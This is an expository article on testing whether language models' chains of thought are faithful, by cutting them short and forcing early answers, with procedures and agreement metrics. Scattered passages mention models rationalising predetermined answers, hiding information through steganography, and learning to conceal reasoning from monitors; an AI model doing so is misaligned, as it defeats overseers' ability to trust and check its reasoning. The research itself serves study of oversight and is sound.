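# Testing whether chain-of-thought explanations are faithful by cutting them short

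## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

A chain of thought is the text that a large language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. The simplest way to get one is to add a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The practice spread because models often do better on hard questions when they write such text first; nobody invented it to show how models work. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well), to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024.

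*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example question about an invented people, the Huhulians. 30% of them own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. Asked what percentage of all Huhulians have at least four, the model wrote 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 and picked the option 7.2%.

Anyone can check that the arithmetic in this text is right, but the text doesn't show whether multiplying 0.24 by 0.3 is what led the model to pick 7.2%. That depends on what happened inside the model, which might have matched the question to a familiar type or settled on 7.2% before it wrote a word. So when people read a chain of thought as an explanation of how the model got its answer, that explanation can be false even if every line of it is true.

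### Faithful, plausible, correct and grounded

An explanation that is true of the model is usually called "faithful". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, apply the term to an explanation that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and Lanham and colleagues adopt their wording. Jacovi and Goldberg were writing about other kinds of explanation, many of them heat maps that highlight the input words that supposedly mattered most to a decision, but their definition applies unchanged to chains of thought.

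They separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

They argue that human judgement therefore cannot test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. As an example, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the explanations would look nicer when the output was correct, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

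Faithfulness is also separate from correctness, because a model can accurately report bad reasoning. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label 1,183 chains of thought from four models. The experts judged 185 chains with correct answers unfaithful and 189 chains with wrong answers faithful, together nearly a third of the set. However, these labels are the kind of human judgement that Jacovi and Goldberg reject. The two annotators' close agreement means that they saw the same warning signs in the text, but it does not establish that those signs correspond to anything inside the model.

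The last term, groundedness, comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches for documents relevant to the user's question and adds passages from them to the prompt, so that the model can use material that is recent, private or too obscure for its parametric memory, meaning what it can recall from training. An answer or explanation is grounded if the retrieved passages support it. Papers on retrieval often call this property "faithfulness" too, but faithfulness relates a text to the process that produced an answer rather than to documents. If a model answers from parametric memory and then cites a passage that happens to agree, the answer is grounded, but the citation falsely implies that the answer came from the passage.

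*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a plausible explanation that is unfaithful even though the answer is correct. A model reaches the correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, but explains the diagnosis with textbook medicine. If the prompt included a textbook page that supported every sentence, the explanation would also be grounded, but it would still be unfaithful because it doesn't describe how the model reached the diagnosis.

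Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a faithful explanation to reflect the model's decision process and also to be sound reasoning. An accurate account of flawed reasoning therefore doesn't count as faithful, though it does under Jacovi and Goldberg's older definition. The older definition is more useful for experiments on chains of thought because it separates how the model got its answer from whether its reasoning was sound.

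Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation only approximates the process it describes, so it loses information, and anyone who looks long enough will find inputs on which the two diverge. They think the search for strictly faithful explanations will probably never succeed, and they would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and kind of question.

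### Three causal pictures

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, use causal diagrams to show how the text and the answer could be related. Three of these relationships matter here.

| Picture | Arrows | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | question → reasoning → answer | the written reasoning alone |
| Common cause | reasoning ← question → answer | the question alone; the reasoning runs alongside |
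| Full connection | question → reasoning → answer, and question → answer | both |

A language model can fit any of the three. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token can draw on everything before it, so the model can use both the question and the reasoning when it writes its answer. Lanham and colleagues point out that the reasoning does not necessarily cause the answer just because it comes first.

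Bao and colleagues tested whether the prompt and the written reasoning each influence the answer directly, by changing one and holding the other fixed. Their models are now old, so the results serve best as illustrations. On school-level word problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 74% right. Accuracy fell to 2% when they replaced the numbers in its reasoning with random ones, but did not change when they instead added a wrong suggestion about the answer to the prompt. This fits a causal chain, in which the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning. On the addition of long numbers, random digits in the reasoning lowered accuracy only from 78% to 76%, while the wrong suggestion cut it to 23%, so the written sums had almost no influence on the answer. On multiplication, both the reasoning and the prompt influenced the answer directly. Random digits took accuracy to zero, and a wrong suggestion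 lowered it from 64% to 49% even with a fully correct calculation in place.

Bao and colleagues say a model is reasoning if it draws its answer from its chain of thought, and explaining if it writes the chain of thought to fit an answer it already has. The distinction is less sharp than their diagrams suggest, because they drew an arrow only where an effect was statistically significant. They drew one for a drop of 1.7 points on a logic dataset of 600 problems, but not for a drop of 2.5 points on another with 204 problems.

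### Post-hoc reasoning and rationalisation

Post-hoc reasoning is a chain of thought that a model writes after its answer is already settled. In the common-cause picture, the reasoning is entirely post-hoc. Under full connection it is a matter of degree, because the question may influence the answer much more than the text does. Rationalisation is post-hoc reasoning that offers reasons other than the ones that settled the answer, as when the model copied the diagnosis and then justified it from the textbook.

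Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, deliberately induced rationalisations. They looked in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, for a trace of a "pre-committed answer", meaning an answer fixed before the chain of thought. They then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. In one case, the model had to decide whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. Without this push, it stated a true premise and answered correctly. When pushed towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and gave the wrong answer, which followed from that false premise. In other cases, the model wrote true premises and then gave an answer that did not follow from them.

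The Messi case is hard to judge by reading the explanation. The text supports the answer, and the answer may even depend on the text, but on one reading the model shaped the text to fit an answer it had to reach. Alternatively, the push may have disturbed the model's stored information about Messi, and the model then accurately reported its reasoning from a corrupted fact. A single example cannot rule this out.

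Lanham and colleagues say that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc.

A strong mathematics student may see the answer to an exam problem at once and still write out the derivation because the exam asks for it. This derivation is post-hoc. It is also an accurate account of how the student reached the answer if they ran quickly through the same steps in their head, but it is a rationalisation if they remembered the answer from last year's paper. If the student would have changed the answer had the derivation come out differently, the answer was not quite settled before they wrote the derivation. A reader cannot distinguish these cases from the written derivation alone.

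The blogger nostalgebraist diagrams the same possibility in *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024). In the diagram, one underlying process produces both the text and the answer, so the text can accurately describe the process without causing the answer.

Conversely, a model's answer might depend heavily on its chain of thought for reasons that a reader cannot see. Lanham and colleagues name two ways this could happen. The model could use the extra tokens to do computation that it never writes down, or it could encode information in word choice and punctuation, a form of steganography (hiding one message inside another). In either case, the reader would get a wrong idea of how the model reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues conclude only that reasoning that is not post-hoc has fewer ways of being unfaithful.

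Shen and colleagues, however, count all post-hoc reasoning as unfaithful, defining it as steps that a model constructs to rationalise a predetermined answer. Their definition leaves no room for the student who ran through the steps quickly. Their finding that about 42% of unfaithful chains were post-hoc therefore does not measure how often post-hoc reasoning is unfaithful.

### Whether to read the chain of thought as an explanation

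Barez and colleagues argue against treating a chain of thought as a faithful explanation in general. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes along many routes in parallel, while a chain of thought describes a single sequence of steps. Asked for the square root of 144, a model may at once recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply something like a square-root procedure, and match the question to similar ones from training. An explanation that reports only one of these routes leaves out the others. They also see no evidence that the training methods that improve performance reward faithful explanation, and they cite experiments in which models follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. They concede that much of the evidence about internal mechanisms comes from smaller models.

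They worry mostly about how people use chains of thought. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that worked with chains of thought also presented them as a way to make a system interpretable, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems. They imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe the text will look for the wrong fault.

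A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it must produce a token. On a problem that needs more steps, nostalgebraist argues, intermediate results have to pass through the chain of thought, which is written in a language people can read. This is a reason to read chains of thought even though they leave things out, as people also do when they explain their decisions. Researchers still use other tools with a comparable flaw, such as changing one component of a network, which may have little effect because a later component compensates. The argument is strongest for hard problems, since a model doesn't need the text to solve easy ones. Training that penalises a model for revealing its reasoning could also teach it to hide that reasoning, as nostalgebraist accepts.

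Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, answer Barez and colleagues more directly. They argue that putting a distributed computation into a few sentences compresses it, so an explanation that omits a cause may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks instead whether the chain of thought holds enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR's experiments suggest that it might.

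The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Barez and colleagues do not demand that a chain of thought match the internal computation step for step, and they would keep using chains of thought for communication. The two sides still dispute how much an explanation can omit before it misleads. A reasonable standard, which Zaman and Srivastava mention, is whether an observer with the explanation could predict what the model will do. Leaving out two of the three routes to the square root of 144 barely affects that prediction. But if the explanation leaves out that a diagnosis came from a resemblance to old cases, the observer will expect the model to handle an unusual patient correctly, and it may not.

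Barez and colleagues also want researchers to check that the written steps affect the answer, by removing or altering steps and seeing whether the answer changes. The simplest version of this check is to cut the text short and ask for the answer early. They regard a chain of thought that has no effect on the answer as effectively misleading. In nostalgebraist's diagram, such a chain of thought could still be an accurate transcript, as it is for the student who ran through the steps quickly.

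## How an explanation is cut and an answer drawn from each part

To run this test, a researcher lets the model finish its chain of thought, removes everything after some point, and makes the model answer from the rest. Lanham and colleagues call this early answering. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call it forced answering in *Reasoning Theater*, and they call the model's answer a forced answer. The text before the cut is a prefix, and the cut itself is a checkpoint. Elsewhere in machine learning, "checkpoint" means a saved stage of a model's training.

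The procedure has six steps:

1. Put a question to the model and let it write a full chain of thought and an answer.
2. Split the chain of thought into *n* pieces, such as sentences.
3. Build *n* + 1 prefixes, starting with an empty one and adding one piece at a time until the chain is complete.
4. Place each prefix after the original question, as if the model had just written it, and add a fixed prompt that calls for the answer at once.
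5. Record the forced answer at each checkpoint, along with its probability where the software reports one.
6. Compare each forced answer with the answer from the complete chain.

Researchers repeat this over many questions. They often sample several chains for each question because a model's output is partly random and its reasoning may differ each time. Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 chains per question.

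Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, give a formal version for reasoning models. With slightly simpler symbols, the input at checkpoint *i* is

*X*ᵢ = *P* + *b* + *C*ᵢ + *e* + *S*

where *P* is the question, *C*ᵢ is the first *i* sentences of the chain of thought, *b* and *e* are the markers that open and close the model's thinking, and *S* is the text that calls for an answer. *X*₀ contains no reasoning and *X*ₙ contains all of it. Only *C*ᵢ differs between checkpoints. If the model always picks its most likely answer, a change from one checkpoint to the next must therefore come from the added sentence.

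### The television question, sentence by sentence

The question about the Huhulians offers five options: (A) 0.084%, (B) 24%, (C) 4.67%, (D) 7.2% and (E) 15.6%. The chain of thought has four sentences, so it has five prefixes, counting the empty one. The table pairs these prefixes with two sets of forced answers. The answers are invented for illustration, except that the real model answered D after the complete chain.

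| Prefix | What the latest sentence adds | Invented answers, if the text matters | Invented answers, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | nothing | B | D |
| One sentence | 30% own at least one television | B | D |
| Two sentences | 24% of those owners have at least four | B | D |
| Three sentences | 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, which is 7.2% | D | D |
| All four | the correct choice is D | D | D |

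In the first set of answers, the model picks 24%, a number from the question, until the third sentence introduces the multiplication and changes its answer. In the second set, the model answers D before reading any reasoning, so the chain of thought makes no difference to its choice, although the model may have done the same multiplication internally.

The first two sentences only restate the question. If the forced answer changed after one of them, it would most likely be because the restatement helped the model parse the question, or because the model was nearly undecided and a small change in the text was enough to change its answer.

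The last sentence names the letter D, so a model that answers D after reading it may only be copying. In Lanham and colleagues' design, the answer at this checkpoint is also the one they compare all the others with, so it has to match. They note that the model almost always states its answer in the final steps of a chain. In this example, the third sentence already gives 7.2%, and the model only has to find that figure among the options. An early match is informative only if the answer has not yet appeared in the text.

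### Where to cut

Lanham and colleagues cut after every sentence. Their chains of thought averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six. They used standard software to find the sentence boundaries. Simply splitting the text at every full stop would cut a number like 0.24 in two.

Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large reasoning models with public weights, and cut their chains at blank lines, which gives one checkpoint per paragraph. Reasoning models write long chains, so this keeps the number of checkpoints manageable, but it can be too coarse for short chains. The Huhulian chain is a single paragraph, so this method would leave only the empty and the complete prefix.

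Sentences are also a poor unit for text full of headings and bullet points. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) therefore treats each heading, each bullet point and each sentence within a paragraph as a separate unit. Dalton used these units in a different experiment, which blocks the model's attention to one unit at a time, but they would work equally well for cutting an explanation short.

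Chains can also be cut at fixed fractions of their length, such as every 10% of the tokens, instead of at natural boundaries. Every chain then has the same number of checkpoints, which makes it easy to average over chains of different lengths. But a cut can land anywhere, including the middle of a number. If numbers and symbols count as words, the halfway point of the Huhulian chain comes after "So 24% of 30%", just before the product. A model that has to answer there already has the calculation set up, which it would not have four words earlier, at the end of the second sentence.

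Cutting at the end of a sentence or paragraph avoids half-finished statements, but it makes chains harder to compare, because the third sentence ends a three-sentence chain but is only halfway through a six-sentence one. Lanham and colleagues therefore plot chains of each length separately. Boppana and colleagues cut at paragraphs, then group the cut points into bins that each cover 5% of the chain. This seems the best compromise for long chains, since every prefix ends with a complete paragraph and results can still be averaged across chains of different lengths.

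The right spacing between checkpoints depends on what the researcher wants to find. Scalena and colleagues cut after every sentence and tracked GPT-OSS 20B's confidence in its answers to competition maths problems. In a typical chain, the largest rise in confidence from a single sentence was 4.6 times the second largest. If one sentence often produces most of the rise, four evenly spaced checkpoints can show which quarter of the chain contains it but not which sentence it is. Cutting after every sentence requires one extra run of the model per sentence. Each run is short, but a long chain needs many of them, and Scalena and colleagues consider this far too much computation for practical use outside research.

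At the other extreme, a researcher can test only the empty prefix. Lanham and colleagues did this when comparing models of different sizes, because it took less computation and they had found it predicted the full test's results well. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies the same shortcut to a model that forecasts events. Forced answers without any reasoning were 50 to 70 times cheaper than ordinary ones and matched the model's usual answer on 67% of test questions. For the other third, the reasoning changed the answer, but this design can't show where in the text that happened.

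### Asking for the answer

A model given half a chain of thought will normally write the other half, so the answer prompt has to prevent this. Lanham and colleagues end the model's turn after the prefix and add a user message asking for the single most likely answer. They then write the start of the model's reply, up to the bracket before the answer letter, so that the natural next token is A, B, C, D or E.

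With a reasoning model, the prompt must also close the thinking. Boppana and colleagues insert the marker that ends DeepSeek-R1's thinking, then begin a JSON record (a common format for structured data) and stop where the answer letter belongs. The original question asks for the answer in this format, so the model only has to complete a record it was already likely to write. They chose this prompt because it most often made the model answer with a letter immediately. Scalena and colleagues close the thinking and add "Therefore, the final answer is", followed by the start of the box that models usually use for maths answers. *Drop the Act* (2026), a paper on training models not to pad their reasoning, uses an instruction to stop and answer.

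The wording of the prompt could affect the result. "Therefore" implies that the reasoning has reached a conclusion, which is false at an early checkpoint and might push the model towards the last number it wrote. Researchers can limit this problem by using the same prompt at every checkpoint, including after the complete chain, but this does not help if the prompt distorts early answers more than late ones. Boppana and colleagues suspect that smaller models do badly at forced answering because cutting off their thinking suddenly produces text unlike anything they would write themselves.

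The prefix can come from a different model than the one that answers. Dalton took three versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, from successive stages of its training, and gave each of them the chains of thought that the others had written for addition problems. For any given chain, the three versions were about equally accurate. Chains written by the version from the last stage, which had been through reinforcement learning, led all three to more correct answers. Swapping chains this way separates how useful a text is from how well a model uses it, but a test of faithfulness must use the model's own text.

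### Reading the answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For multiple-choice questions, Lanham and colleagues therefore read off the probability of each option's letter, without having the model write an answer. This also reveals changes in confidence that the answer alone would hide. For example, the probability of option D could rise from 51% to 95% while the answer remains D.

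Boppana and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the four letters so that they add up to one, counting only letters among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. If the model was about to write "Wait" and gave the four letters a combined probability of 2%, rescaling could still make one of them look like a confident answer. It would be safer to report the combined probability as well.

For open questions, the model has to write out its answer. Researchers usually use greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, so that the result doesn't depend on chance. They then need a way to decide whether two answers are equivalent, since 0.5 and 1/2 should match. Scalena and colleagues use a program to check this. *Drop the Act* converts numbers to a standard form and, for programming problems, runs the code the model was forced to write against a set of test cases.

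Scalena and colleagues also measure confidence by the probability of the answer's first token. This fails when different answers begin with the same token, as 72 and 75 might if the model writes one digit at a time. They discard chains with such a collision and report an average collision rate of 9%.

A lucky match is unlikely on an open question. With five options, a model that guesses at random will match its final answer a fifth of the time, and a model that has only a rough estimate can pick the nearest option. But open answers depend on the model following the required format. For addition problems, Lanham and colleagues asked for a whole number between two tags, and they had to exclude their two smallest models, which did not do this consistently.

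A researcher must also decide what to compare the forced answers with. *Drop the Act* uses the correct answer and looks for the first checkpoint at which the model gives it. If the model never does, the chain counts as "uncommitted", even though the model may have settled on a wrong answer before it wrote anything. *Drop the Act* warns that an uncommitted chain is not necessarily faithful. Scalena and colleagues compare the forced answers with the model's own answer after the complete chain, right or wrong. This is better for testing explanations, because people need explanations of wrong answers at least as much as of right ones. Where the model's answers vary from one run to the next, a single final answer may be a fluke, so *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compares them with the model's most frequent answer.

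Scalena and colleagues leave out chains where the model already answers correctly from the empty prefix, and chains where the reasoning raises its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They wanted to find where useful reasoning stops, so they needed chains that contained some. But the chains they left out are the most likely to be post-hoc, so their averages cannot show how common post-hoc reasoning is.

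### When the model goes on calculating

Some models do not answer when told to. *OS-Pruner* (2026), a paper on shortening chains of thought to save computation, cuts off models' thinking and compares forcing a boxed answer with letting them write freely. When the cut came very early, several models kept reasoning in the part of the output meant for the answer. GPT-OSS 20B, however, gave only a final answer when instructed to.

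If the model keeps reasoning after the cut, its answer rests on the prefix plus the new reasoning, so it is of little use to the test. Counting the answer as a match makes the original text look less necessary than it was. Counting it as a mismatch assumes that the model had no answer at the cut, which the researcher doesn't know. Boppana and colleagues prevent this by allowing the model exactly one token, which is enough for a letter. An open answer needs more tokens, so the researcher has to start the answer for the model, check the output for new reasoning and report the cases that contain it separately.

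The same thing can happen at the end of a complete chain. In one example from *OS-Pruner*, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had to multiply polynomials. Its chain of thought covered how to multiply them and match the terms, but stopped before reaching the product and left the rest of the work for the answer section. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems that includes many questions of this kind, models scored higher when they could write freely.

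For such a chain, the model can give two answers from the complete prefix, one when left alone and one when forced to answer. Scalena and colleagues use the forced answer, which keeps the comparison fair because the model answers under the same conditions at every checkpoint. However, it may not be the answer a user would have seen. Where the two differ, the match rate (the share of cases in which the early and final answers agree) measures the model's behavior under the test rather than in normal use.

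### Letting the model write a new continuation

A researcher can also cut the chain and let the model finish it again. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) remove the last quarter of the model's output, have the model write a new ending, and check whether it reaches the same answer. They call the rate at which answers reappear prefix consistency.

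Letting the model continue from the cut tests something different from forcing an answer. If the Huhulian chain is cut after two sentences, a model that cannot do the multiplication in its head might answer B when forced, but would probably write out the multiplication and reach D if allowed to continue. The forced answer shows what the model can answer from the text so far, while the continuation shows where the reasoning tends to lead from there. A matching regenerated answer is therefore not evidence that the model had settled on it before the cut, because the model may have worked it out afresh.

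Iwase and colleagues wanted to pick out correct answers rather than test explanations. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many chains of thought and take the most frequent answer. They found that regeneration reproduced correct answers more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five open-weight reasoning models and four sets of maths and science problems. On olympiad-level science problems, GPT-OSS 120B reproduced 66% of its correct answers and 22% of its wrong ones. The gap varied widely, and for Nemotron 2 9B, one of the smaller models, the figures on the same problems were 45% and 37.5%.

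They use the gap to weight the votes. Each original chain is paired with its new ending, and an answer scores 1 if both give it and ½ if only one does. The version they recommend for hard problems cubes the score, so an answer that both give counts eight times as much as one that only one gives. An answer that appears only in the new ending also gets a vote, so the method can find a correct answer missing from the original sample.

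For a question with only two possible answers, they prove that weighted voting over enough samples settles on the correct one whenever the model's chance of giving it in a single attempt is greater than

*r*_W / (*r*_C + *r*_W)

where *r*_C and *r*_W are the rates at which correct and wrong answers reappear. Ordinary voting needs a chance greater than one half. With the science figures for GPT-OSS 120B, the threshold would fall to about 25%, although those figures are averages over many problems with more than two possible answers, so this is only an illustration.

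The weighted vote came close to the best accuracy of ordinary voting while using a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and 21 times fewer in the best case. It helped little where a single attempt was already nearly as accurate as a vote, and it fails when the same wrong answer reliably reappears. Iwase and colleagues also tested an earlier method, SubthoughtReasoner, which regenerates from many points along a single chain and takes the most common result. It did not consistently beat ordinary voting when both used the same amount of compute.

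On the science problems, GPT-OSS 120B abandoned more than three quarters of its wrong answers when it rewrote only the last quarter of its output. In those cases, the first three quarters of the chain of thought had not determined the answer. This result applies to problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, because Iwase and colleagues could calculate both rates only for those. They make no claim about why correct answers are more stable.

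### What access the test needs

A researcher must be able to see the chain of thought exactly as the model wrote it, put part of it back, and have the model continue from there. Measuring the model's confidence also requires the probabilities of the next token. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines has all of this. Hosted services can also be enough. For example, Boppana and colleagues collected the responses of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B through OpenRouter, which sells access to models run by other companies.

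Closed commercial models are harder to test. Iwase and colleagues point out, without naming them, that many of the leading ones hide their reasoning or show only a summary, which rules out their method. Forced answering also requires access to the raw reasoning. In addition, the interface must accept a partial chain of thought as the model's own, which some interfaces may not do even if they return the raw reasoning. Vendors can change what they expose with any release, so both features need to be checked in the model's current documentation.

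Each workaround changes what is tested. Cutting up a summary tests text that the model did not reason with. If a partial chain is pasted into the user's message, the model may treat it as someone else's work and rely on it more or less than on its own. Asking a model with hidden reasoning to explain itself step by step in its visible reply produces text to cut, but the model may have already reached its answer in the hidden part. Lanham and colleagues did not face these obstacles with their own closed model because nearly all of them worked at Anthropic, which built it.

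## How agreement between partial and full answers is measured

Forcing an answer at every checkpoint produces several answers for each chain of thought, which researchers must summarize in a few numbers to compare tasks or models. Most measures are based on the match rate, but they differ in how they account for chance, confidence and the model's ability, and two of them can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

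### The match rate and the area over its curve

Let *f* be the share of the chain of thought that the model sees before it has to answer, from 0 for the empty prefix to 1 for the complete chain. Over *N* chains, the match rate is

*M*(*f*) = (number of chains whose forced answer at *f* equals the answer after the complete chain) / *N*

*M*(1) is always 1. Lanham and colleagues treat a high match rate before the end as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. If more text no longer changes the model's answer, the model probably reached its conclusion before it wrote that text.

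The area over the curve (AOC) sums up the match rates at all checkpoints in one number. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points on the curve with straight lines and adds up the area beneath them:

AOC = 1 − Σ (*f*ₖ₊₁ − *f*ₖ) × [*M*(*f*ₖ) + *M*(*f*ₖ₊₁)] / 2

Here is an invented example with five checkpoints and questions that have four options. The last column corrects for lucky matches, as explained below.

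| Share of the chain kept | Match rate | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 75% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The four strips under the curve have average heights of 0.425, 0.525, 0.75 and 0.95, and each is 0.25 wide. The area under the curve is therefore 0.6625, and the AOC is 0.3375. If the researcher cut these chains at a random point, the forced answer would differ from the final one about a third of the time. A higher AOC means the answer depends on more of the text. Lanham and colleagues found values from 0.02 on easy school science questions to 0.44 on algebra word problems.

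Because their chains varied in length, Lanham and colleagues computed a separate AOC for each number of sentences and then took a weighted average:

AOC = Σ *w*_L × AOC_L

where *w*_L is the fraction of chains that have *L* sentences. If 70% of chains had four sentences and an AOC of 0.30, and 30% had six sentences and an AOC of 0.50, the task would score 0.36. Weighting stops a handful of unusually long chains from dominating the result, but it doesn't make chains of different lengths comparable. Suppose a model with four options matches its final answer only by luck until the very last sentence. With the trapezoid rule, its AOC is 0.625 if the chains have three sentences and about 0.69 if they have six, because the line that climbs to 1 over the last sentence covers a larger share of a short chain.

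Chains that behave very differently can also produce the same AOC. When the checkpoints are close together, the AOC is about 0.5 if half of the chains match from the start and the other half match only at the end. It is also about 0.5 if every chain switches to its final answer halfway through. In the first case, half of the explanations are candidates for post-hoc reasoning from beginning to end, and in the second case none are. The match-rate curve distinguishes the two cases, so papers that report an AOC should also show the curve.

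### Correcting for lucky matches

Some matches are luck. If *c* is the match rate expected from random guessing, such as 0.25 with four options, the chance-corrected agreement is

(*M*(*f*) − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

At the halfway point of the example, the corrected value is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.47. The same correction divides the AOC by 1 − *c*, which raises it from 0.3375 to 0.45. The correction makes little difference for open questions and matters most when comparing tasks with different numbers of options.

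Setting *c* to 0.25 assumes that the model picks each letter equally often. Suppose instead that it picks A 70% of the time and each of the other letters 10% of the time, whatever the question. Two independent picks would then agree 52% of the time (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), and the corrected agreement at the halfway point would fall from 0.47 to 0.17. A researcher can estimate *c* from how often the model picks each letter.

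### The answer-change rate at the empty prefix

A shortcut is to test only the empty prefix and report the answer-change rate, the share of questions on which the model gives a different answer with a chain of thought than without one. This rate is 1 − *M*(0), or 0.60 in the example.

The answer-change rate does not measure how much of the text the answer depends on. If the match rate rises from 0.40 to 1.00 over the first quarter of the chain and stays there, the AOC is only 0.075, and the other three quarters of the text could be padding. If the match rate stays at 0.40 until the last quarter and then rises to 1.00, the AOC is 0.525. The answer-change rate is 0.60 in both cases. Lanham and colleagues checked it against the AOC on eight multiple-choice tasks, where chains averaged four sentences and so had little room for padding. Chains from reasoning models can be hundreds of sentences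 long, so the answer-change rate needs to be checked again before anyone relies on it for those models.

### The gap in probability

The match rate misses changes in confidence that leave the answer the same, and it exaggerates small ones that tip it over. If the probability of the final answer rises from 49% to 51% on a question with two options, the forced answer changes even though almost nothing has happened. Measuring the probability directly avoids both problems:

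gap(*f*) = *P*(final answer | question, complete chain) − *P*(final answer | question, prefix at *f*)

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measured this gap to check whether small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, used their chains of thought. They had trained the models on school maths problems to study whether reinforcement learning makes the chains harder to read. A model that settled on its answer early would show a gap near zero from the start. In nearly all of their models, the final answer became more probable as the prefix grew, so they concluded that the models did use their chains. The exception was a group of Gemma models trained on worked examples.

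A gap in probability, like a late match, can arise because the model copies an answer already stated in the text. It would be better to measure how much the probability rises up to the last prefix that doesn't contain the answer. Averages can also mislead, because a prefix can make the final answer more probable than the complete chain does, and these negative gaps cancel out positive ones.

### Agreement and accuracy

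All of these measures compare the model with itself. Many papers plot accuracy instead, which compares the forced answers with the correct ones:

*A*(*f*) = (number of chains whose forced answer at *f* is correct) / *N*

A chain of thought can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) reports that Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023, answered 44% of a set of logic exam questions correctly without a chain of thought and 42% with one. The model's answer differed between the two conditions on 42% of the questions. Accuracy stayed similar because the reasoning turned some wrong answers into right ones and about as many right answers into wrong ones.

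Tests of explanations therefore need to measure agreement, and Sullivan and Koller also used it when they tested whether other models could follow a chain of thought. They showed three small models the first part of a chain and had them guess the final answer. A guess counted if it matched the original model's final answer, whether or not that answer was right. The small models were not shown the question, which prevented them from solving the problem themselves.

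Accuracy is instead suited to finding out when the model can solve the problem. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses it to look for latent reasoning, meaning steps a model carries out internally without writing them down. It samples up to ten forced answers per prefix and reports their accuracy alongside the share of prefixes that already contain the correct answer. Where accuracy is high but few prefixes contain the answer, the model must be getting it by some means other than copying. Researchers could also make the match rate more informative by counting how often the prefix already contains the model's own final answer. This count is most useful early in the chain.

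### When the answer settles

A match rate describes a set of chains. For a single chain, a researcher may want to know the point at which the model made up its mind. One definition takes the first checkpoint at which the forced answer hits the target:

first hit = min { *i* : answer at *i* = target }

Another takes the last point at which the answer switches, after which it stays on the target until the end:

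last switch = min { *i* : answer at *j* = target for every *j* ≥ *i* }

Suppose the forced answers to a question, starting from the empty prefix, are D, B, B, D, D. If D is the target, the first hit is at the empty prefix and the last switch is at the fourth checkpoint.

*Drop the Act* finds the first point at which the model's partial answer is correct and calls every later step performative, because the model could already have given that answer. In this example, that would include the step that led the model away from D and the one that brought it back. The first correct answer can also be luck. A model that guesses at random among four options at five checkpoints will be correct at least once 76% of the time.

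*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) uses the last switch to study mistakes by models that answer questions about images. It counts a model as having settled on its final wrong answer at a checkpoint if that option ranks first there and at every later checkpoint. By this definition, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had settled on 33.8% of its wrong answers by the midpoint of its reasoning, averaged over five sets of questions.

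The last switch errs in the opposite direction, because one odd forced answer near the end makes it late. If a model settles on its answer at the start but still has a 5% chance of giving a different one at each of 20 checkpoints, it will do so at least once in 64% of chains. Adding checkpoints therefore tends to make the first hit earlier and the last switch later, even if the model doesn't change.

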